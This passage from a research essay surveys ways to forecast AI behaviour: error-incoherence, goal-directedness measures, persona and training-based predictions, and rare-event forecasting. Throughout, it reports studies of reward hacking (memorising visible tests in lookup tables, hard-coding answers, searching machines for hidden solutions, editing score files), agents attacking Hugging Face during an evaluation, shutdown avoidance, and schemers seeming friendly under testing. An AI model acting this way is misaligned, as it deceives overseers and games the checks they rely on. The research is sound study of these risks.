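Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, so length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Combining several answers reduced it more. Averaging E answers cuts the variance to about 1/E of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged. In the example with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence to 50 per cent. But an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo.

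### Larger models

The results for size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that finds the minimum of a function step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. In a survey of 15 people, some listed AI models, animals, people and organizations, and separate groups then ranked the entries by intelligence and by coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

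In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM argued that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the study's experiments. He also pointed out that the small networks missed the lowest point because they weren't capable enough, so their failure is little evidence about a capable AI with the wrong goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero.

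Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, agreed about the broken model. He said the effect of size is complex but the effect of length is extremely robust, and that smarter models will take on longer tasks. He also apologized for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had written too hastily, and they revised it. Another author said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. They hadn't studied how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another.

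A later re-measurement found a more technical problem. In the experiments on model size, each answer is a single letter, and the main version of the measure averages the logarithms of the probabilities. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), this makes the average answer almost identical to the most common one. If the most common answer is right, the bias vanishes and all the error counts as variance, however rarely the model gets the question wrong. Here is what the formula gives if a model only ever chooses between the right answer and one wrong one:

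| Right answer | Wrong answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 60% | 40% | about 100% |
| 99% | 1% | about 100% |

Larger models answer more of the hard questions correctly, which moves those questions down the table. The apparent rise in error-incoherence on hard questions could therefore come entirely from better accuracy. Hägele and colleagues got similar results when they measured error by squared distance, but that doesn't remove the problem, because with only one wrong answer, error-incoherence on that measure equals accuracy and still rises as the model improves. Their main results for Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models are less exposed to this technical problem because they asked those models for the probability of each answer instead of a letter.

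### Whether inconsistent failure is reassuring

The LessWrong discussion includes a better argument for the study's relevance than the evidence on size does. Yudkowsky and others expect AI to become generally capable before it reliably has the goals its developers intended. In an unfamiliar situation, such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures would be some evidence against this prediction.

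The evidence researchers find about how consistently an AI pursues goals depends on which situations they test. RobertM replied that an AI deceiving its developers would seem friendly for as long as they were testing it. Sohl-Dickstein thinks that such an AI fits the framework, because consistently bringing about an outcome that nobody wanted is bias. But researchers would measure that bias only if their tests included situations in which the AI acts on its real goal. If it behaved well throughout the tests, they would record only its ordinary mistakes.

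An AI could also pick a different wrong goal on each attempt and pursue it relentlessly. Its errors would have high variance, yet any one attempt could be dangerous. To detect this, researchers need to examine how errors are related within an attempt. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. If an agent goes wrong 2 per cent of the time after a correct step, it would go wrong at least 22 per cent of the time after a mistake. Agents that write software usually fail to notice their mistakes but recover anyway with the help of error messages and other feedback. Agents that operate a computer's screen notice more of their mistakes but get stuck because they lack such feedback. These errors persist, but they look more like confusion than pursuit of a different goal.

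### Newer models and longer tasks

Sonnet 4 and the other models in the study were among the best available in summer 2025. There seems to be no published measurement of error-incoherence in the strongest models of 2026, but newer models still vary between attempts. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares pairs of identically configured runs on web development tasks, with the models' randomness set to zero. The model M2.7 passed in one run and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent), and GLM-5 did so on 12.7 per cent.

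We can't work out error-incoherence from these figures alone. The variance should be about half the share of tasks that change, or 0.06 for M2.7. Its error-incoherence would be about 12 per cent if it failed half the tasks, but about 58 per cent if it failed only a tenth of them.

Variation isn't always a fault. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve machine-learning methods for each of six scientific problems. Improvements from competent engineering were similar in every run, while those that depended on a new insight varied more. A commenter on the Hot Mess study also pointed out that in some games a good player has to vary her moves, because an opponent could exploit a predictable pattern.

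Meanwhile, agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. By May it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

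This doesn't contradict the Hot Mess result, because METR's estimate doesn't depend on whether failures are consistent. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks. If it has a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, its error-incoherence is 50 per cent. If it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the others, its error-incoherence is zero. METR would give it the same score in both cases. But success on the longer tasks does show that agents are consistent enough to pursue a goal for more than a few minutes.

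A lower success rate on long tasks isn't evidence that an agent has forgotten its goal. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will complete 82 per cent of 20-step tasks but only 13 per cent of 200-step tasks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes testing the same agent on short stages of a task, each from a fixed starting point, and then checking whether its complete runs go worse than those results predict. Only a shortfall from that prediction would need another explanation, such as the agent forgetting its goal.

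### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Error-incoherence compares a system's behaviour with what its developers wanted. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how well you can predict a system by assuming it is pursuing some goal. They take the idea from Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it.

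To turn this into a number, they need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. They don't want to assume that the agent is perfect, so they allow every level of competence. For a single decision, they use the formula that Ortega and Braun derived from the cost of information, with equal initial probabilities. It makes P_β(a), the probability that an agent with utility function U chooses act a, proportional to e^(βU(a)), and a higher β means a more competent agent. The maximum-entropy measure of goal-directedness, or MEG, is

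MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available acts, and the average is over what the agent actually does. MEG therefore measures how much better we can predict the agent's acts with the best-fitting β than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse can run left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is log 2, which also predicts 80 per cent. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19. We can also calculate error-incoherence for the same mouse by counting a missed piece of cheese as a failure:

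| Runs towards the cheese | Error-incoherence | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.64 |

When the mouse improves from 50 to 99 per cent, its error-incoherence and its goal-directedness both rise. So a system with high error-incoherence can still be pursuing a goal.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum MEG score, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MEG also doesn't distinguish between the driver wanting to be far from the airport and her wanting to reach it but getting every decision backwards. MacDermott and colleagues mention that you could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance.

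If the goal is unknown, we can search for the utility function that best predicts the agent's behavior. This can find a narrower goal than the one we had in mind. Suppose there are four exits with cheese at two of them, and the mouse always takes the same one of those two. If we assume it just wants cheese, our best prediction gives each exit with cheese a probability of one half, and MEG is 0.69. If we assume it wants to leave by that particular exit, MEG is 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same pattern with agents in a small grid with a cliff. As they made the goal easier to reach, MEG for the official goal fell, but the best-fitting goal still predicted the agents' behavior well, because they always headed for the nearest goal squares.

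Shah's problem also comes back in the search. If the utility function can rank the system's own actions, every system that never varies its behaviour gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by specifying in advance which features of the world the goal may concern, and leaving out the system's actions. For this reason, they don't think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be very informative. If the specified features leave out the one that the system's goal actually concerns, the score will be misleadingly low. To compute MEG, you must also be able to run other behaviours in the same environment, and the score may change if the environment does.

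Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, test whether a model that is given a goal uses its full ability to achieve it. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so they distinguish between a model's capabilities and its willingness to use them in a task that combines several of them. For example, a model might compare ten prices accurately when asked to, but look at only three when asked to book the cheapest flight. It would then not be fully using its ability.

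Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Similarly, Zhou and Ackerman found that models write better when told to try hard. In both cases, the models could have done better with the abilities they already had. But these models were from 2025 or earlier, and developers have strong commercial reasons to train newer ones to use more of their ability.

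### Tests of instrumental behaviour

If capable agents pursue similar means whatever their goals are, we should be able to observe them doing so. But it is hard to tell a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect its goal only through some intermediate step, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the goal. Suppose an agent wants a yacht, and its choices affect whether it gets one only through how much money it has. From its behaviour, it will seem to want money at least as much as a yacht. To test whether it wants money for its own sake, we could change its surroundings so that money no longer buys yachts, and see whether it still collects money.

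*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses similar changes. The researchers first check what the agent can do, so they don't mistake inability to reach a goal for failure to pursue it. They then alter its environment and give it tasks with several goals, some of which are only means to others. They also look for information about the goal in the model's internal activity before and after it reasons.

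Other tests ask models about survival. Hägele and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers to one question about being disconnected in almost every attempt, even with the same wording. They picked this question because its answers were among the most variable, so it isn't typical. But a researcher who asked it only once could have reported either that the model wanted to survive or that it didn't.

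Researchers disagree about whether the prompt explains why a model acts to avoid shutdown. Before its special training, the Qwen model in Cullen and colleagues' experiment often gave something up to influence its shutdown. But a model that only maximized the score in the prompt would do the same whenever doing so raised the expected score. Researchers could test this explanation by giving no extra score for longer runs, or by telling the model that shutdown should go ahead. If the model then stopped doing this, it would have no general drive to survive.

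That result wouldn't refute instrumental convergence. A goal in a prompt can give an agent a reason to stay switched on just as well as a goal from training can, and people who use AI agents nearly always give them a goal. But the prompt matters for prediction, because a forecaster who knows the behaviour depends on the prompt can expect a different instruction to prevent that behaviour.

During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which would help an agent get a high score on any task. The attack looks more like reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways its developers didn't intend, than like a random accident or a drive to survive. Hägele and colleagues had argued that reward hacking would become relatively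 more important if AI systems turned out not to pursue unintended goals consistently.

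## Predicting AI behaviour from character, training or past frequencies

A forecaster can try to predict reward hacking without assuming that an agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a program that converts dates from one format to another, and supplies ten tests. After several failed attempts, the agent notices that it could store the ten expected answers in a table and look them up. The program would then pass every test and fail on almost any other date.

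*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests that combine several features. Every model could pass all the visible tests, but the gap between the two scores grew as tasks became more complex. The agents sometimes wrote parts that didn't work together and sometimes memorized the visible tests in lookup tables.

Expected utility theory's prediction here depends on the agent's goal. Suppose the agent only wants the developer to accept its work, gives an honest attempt a 30 per cent chance of success, and expects a reviewer to catch a lookup table with probability c. The table's chance of being accepted is then 1 − c, so the agent will cheat if c is below 0.7. If an easier task raises the honest attempt's chance to 80 per cent, it will cheat only if c is below 0.2. But if it wants a program that converts dates, the table is worthless and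 it will keep trying to write the program.

### Asking what the character would do

Developers build an AI assistant in two main stages. Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text, including what real and fictional people would say. Post-training then adjusts it to answer as a helpful assistant. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models play roles. Ajayi and colleagues associate Shanahan's group with the view that a model is a superposition of possible characters and has no single stable identity. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think post-training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant.

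For every training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. They predict that the Assistant will become more like that character in other situations. This explains why a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests began expressing a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious. The model didn't become malicious when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, so a forecaster who looked only at the code would have missed the difference.

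Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this spread of bad behaviour. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

If the coding agent plays a conscientious programmer, we should expect it to admit that it is stuck. But if training rewarded it for writing lookup tables nobody asked for, we should expect it to play someone who cheats, perhaps even in work unrelated to code.

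Even a conscientious character might give in under pressure. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports exploratory results in which repeated failure and criticism raised the rate of cheating among three models from 68 to 86 per cent, while a threat of shutdown made no difference. An expected utility maximizer might also cheat more after repeated failures, because they lower its estimate of what honest work can achieve.

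*Breaking Bad* (2026) helps to separate these explanations. It used 1,774 stories about everyday tasks, none involving cheating, to find a direction in a model's internal activity that represents a task going badly. In a Qwen model, activity along this direction distinguished runs that would end in cheating from honest failures about five turns in advance. Increasing this activity made the agent cheat more, while reducing it moderately made the agent try honest fixes for longer, even though it still regarded the tests as impossible. An agent that wanted only to pass, and thought honest work couldn't succeed, would have had no reason to keep trying honest fixes. Stronger suppression is less informative, because it stopped the cheating by making the agent unable to recognise its own failures.

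Forecasts from character are less reliable when the model plays the character badly. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, then apologized and said it was true. They suggest that the model was trying to combine conflicting ideas about the Assistant. That may be right, but if a forecaster can blame any uncharacteristic behaviour on bad acting, the theory rules out very little. She has to say beforehand which mistakes come from the character and which from the model's limited ability.

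A system can also deceive people without playing a dishonest character. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob tells the truth about what he knows, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system knows. To predict the switch, you have to know what training rewarded as well as what Alice and Bob are like.

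### Asking what training rewarded

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed in 2022, holds that reward strengthens whatever processes in a system led to that reward. The system ends up with many influences on its behaviour, each active in situations like those that produced it, and reward itself need not be one of its goals. If writing lookup tables earned the coding agent reward on hard tasks, we should expect it to write them on similar tasks.

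Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model covers more possibilities. According to a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the forecaster begins with the selection process and asks which patterns of thought would cause their own survival. Three kinds would do so:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence after training because it would help them achieve some other long-term goal.
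- Kludges want a mixture of things that happened to earn reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the user.

If lookup tables earn the most reward, a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge will all write them during training, but they may behave very differently afterwards. Suppose the coding agent can now edit the file that stores its score, which it could never do in training. A fitness-seeker that wants a high score has a reason to edit it. A schemer might leave it alone to avoid losing the developer's trust, and a kludge might not see the file as an opportunity. A developer who knows only that the agent cheats in training can't tell which of these to expect.

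Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reports that coding models behaved as one would expect if they had been rewarded for shortcuts. He gave them 20 hard tasks from large software projects, after removing the later versions that contained the solutions. Nearly every model still searched for an existing answer, first in the project's history, then in its raw storage, then on the rest of the computer, mostly for the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned this in training environments where the answers were available.

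He tested finished models, though, and didn't vary their training. An agent that wanted to pass and thought somebody might have left the answer behind would search in the same places. To test his explanation, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, leave the answers where only one copy can find them, and compare how both behave on tasks where no answers have been left.

The selection model also leaves out what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that such reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. It also predicts that motives will change after training as AI systems get better at remembering and at communicating with each other. The model's predictions may therefore be more accurate for a newly trained agent than for one that has worked alongside others for a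 year.

### Counting how often it happens

A forecaster can also ignore motives and rely on past frequencies. If agents used lookup tables on 2 per cent of last year's tasks, she can predict 2 per cent for this year. This is harder if the behaviour never came up in testing. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of cheating on each task. A test of 1,000 tasks will show no cheating 99 per cent of the time, but over 100,000 tasks the agent has a 63 per cent chance of cheating at least once.

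Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the behaviour, either by running it many times or from the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. They then use the ten riskiest prompts to extrapolate to a larger number. If p is the risk of the worst prompt among n, they assume that

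−log p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from those ten prompts. For example, −log p might halve each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which means that p becomes its own square root:

| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 32% |

Someone who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably not see the behaviour, but the forecast is that 100,000 prompts will include one that produces it about a third of the time.

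Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical and biological information, and used the results from 900 prompts to predict the worst risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases. They also predicted how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, without assuming that it wanted power or survival. But the prompts used to make the forecasts came from the same source as the prompts used to check them, and people may use a released model quite differently.

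To make the test more like real use, OpenAI researchers took conversations that users had had with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the rates predicted this way had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale.

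You can get a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are common and which are rare, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

The worst prediction was for a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

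A change in the mix of tasks can cause similar errors. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents hard-coded the expected answers on at most 2.1 per cent of clearly specified problems, but on 22 to 44 per cent of ambiguous ones. (The rates for ambiguous problems are all multiples of one-ninth, so there may have been only nine such problems.) Suppose an agent cheats on 1 per cent of clear problems and 40 per cent of ambiguous ones. If 5 per cent of the problems in a test are ambiguous, it will cheat on about 3 per cent of the test. If half of its users' problems are ambiguous, it will cheat on more than 20 per cent of those users' problems. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also found that estimates for rare behaviours, such as endlessly repetitive answers, depended heavily on how they generated the prompts.

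Past frequencies are least useful when an agent can do something new. Old conversations can't show how often an agent will edit its score file if no earlier agent had access to one.

### Telling the forecasts apart

The table below illustrates how each approach applies to the agent with the date converter, given one plausible assumption about the agent's goal, character or training. It does not report experimental results.

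| Change in the situation | Expected utility: it wants a high score | Character: a conscientious programmer | Training: a habit of writing lookup tables | Past frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer will probably catch a table | Stops cheating if honest work now has the better chance | Doesn't cheat either way | Keeps writing tables | Same rate as before |
| It can edit its score file | Edits the file if it expects to get away with it | Leaves the file alone and says it is stuck | Writes a table | No forecast |
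| The developer criticizes it, but its chances stay the same | No change | May give in and cheat | No change, unless criticism went with cheating in training | Same rate as before |

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested something like the first change by adding a "guardian" cue, named after criminologists' term for someone whose presence deters crime. GPT-5.6 cheated 97 per cent of the time without the cue and 75 per cent with it. The drop counts against a fixed habit and fits an agent that weighs the risk of getting caught, but it also fits a character who behaves better when watched. DeepSeek and Qwen models cheated about as often with the cue as without it, which fits a habit but could also fit agents for which cheating was still worth the risk.

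The score file would be a better test because no habit or past frequency covers it, and a conscientious programmer would treat it differently from an agent that wants a high score. Researchers could separate the two further by varying the chance of detection and the difficulty of the task. An agent with the goal and beliefs from the original example should switch at c = 0.7 on the hard task and c = 0.2 on the easier one. A nervous character might also cheat less as the risk rises, but its character doesn't imply those two figures.

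### Whether these approaches replace decision theory

Most forecasts from character still rely on goals and beliefs. Marks and colleagues predict that because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, it won't want its developers to retrain it to answer them. Bostrom used the same reasoning when he argued that agents with a wide range of goals would have reason to keep them. The selection model uses decision theory too, since the forecaster must work out what a fitness-seeker or a schemer would do to get what it wants. These approaches can therefore supply the goal, which decision theory doesn't specify.

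They can also supply the beliefs. Levine gives the example of a drone that is trying to deliver a pizza, but its map marks a motorway as the address, so it leaves the pizza in traffic. If the coding agent learned in training that answers are usually hidden somewhere on the computer, a forecaster who knows this can predict a search that would otherwise look pointless.

*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* suggests reconstructing the principles a model follows from its behaviour, its explanations and its internal activity. Many sets of principles would fit the behaviour alone, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The explanations and internal activity could rule some of these out, if researchers can interpret them correctly.

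But the approaches conflict with decision theory in places. If a model imitates people, we should expect it to copy their inconsistencies. The hyperbolic curve that fitted GPT-4o's choices about delayed rewards may be an example, since such curves often fit people's choices too. A kludge can also have habits that no sensible goal explains. You can always find a utility function that fits its behaviour afterwards, but you would predict its next action better from its training.

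Someone who favours decision theory might reply that this is true only of present systems. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from random starting points, without human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character. They think this is more likely if developers train AI for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. A more capable agent will also find more opportunities that past frequencies don't cover.

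So far there is little sign of this shift. Developers greatly increased post-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't find that character became a worse guide to behaviour, though they describe this as an intuitive impression. Later AI assistants also learn from text about earlier ones during pre-training, which may give them a character to imitate even in unfamiliar work.

Even if character and training become worse guides, decision theory won't necessarily become a better one. A forecaster who can no longer infer an agent's goals from its character or training has lost two of her best sources for its utility function. She could still expect it to take free resources that would help with almost any goal, but she couldn't predict whether it would fill in the lookup table or fix the date converter.
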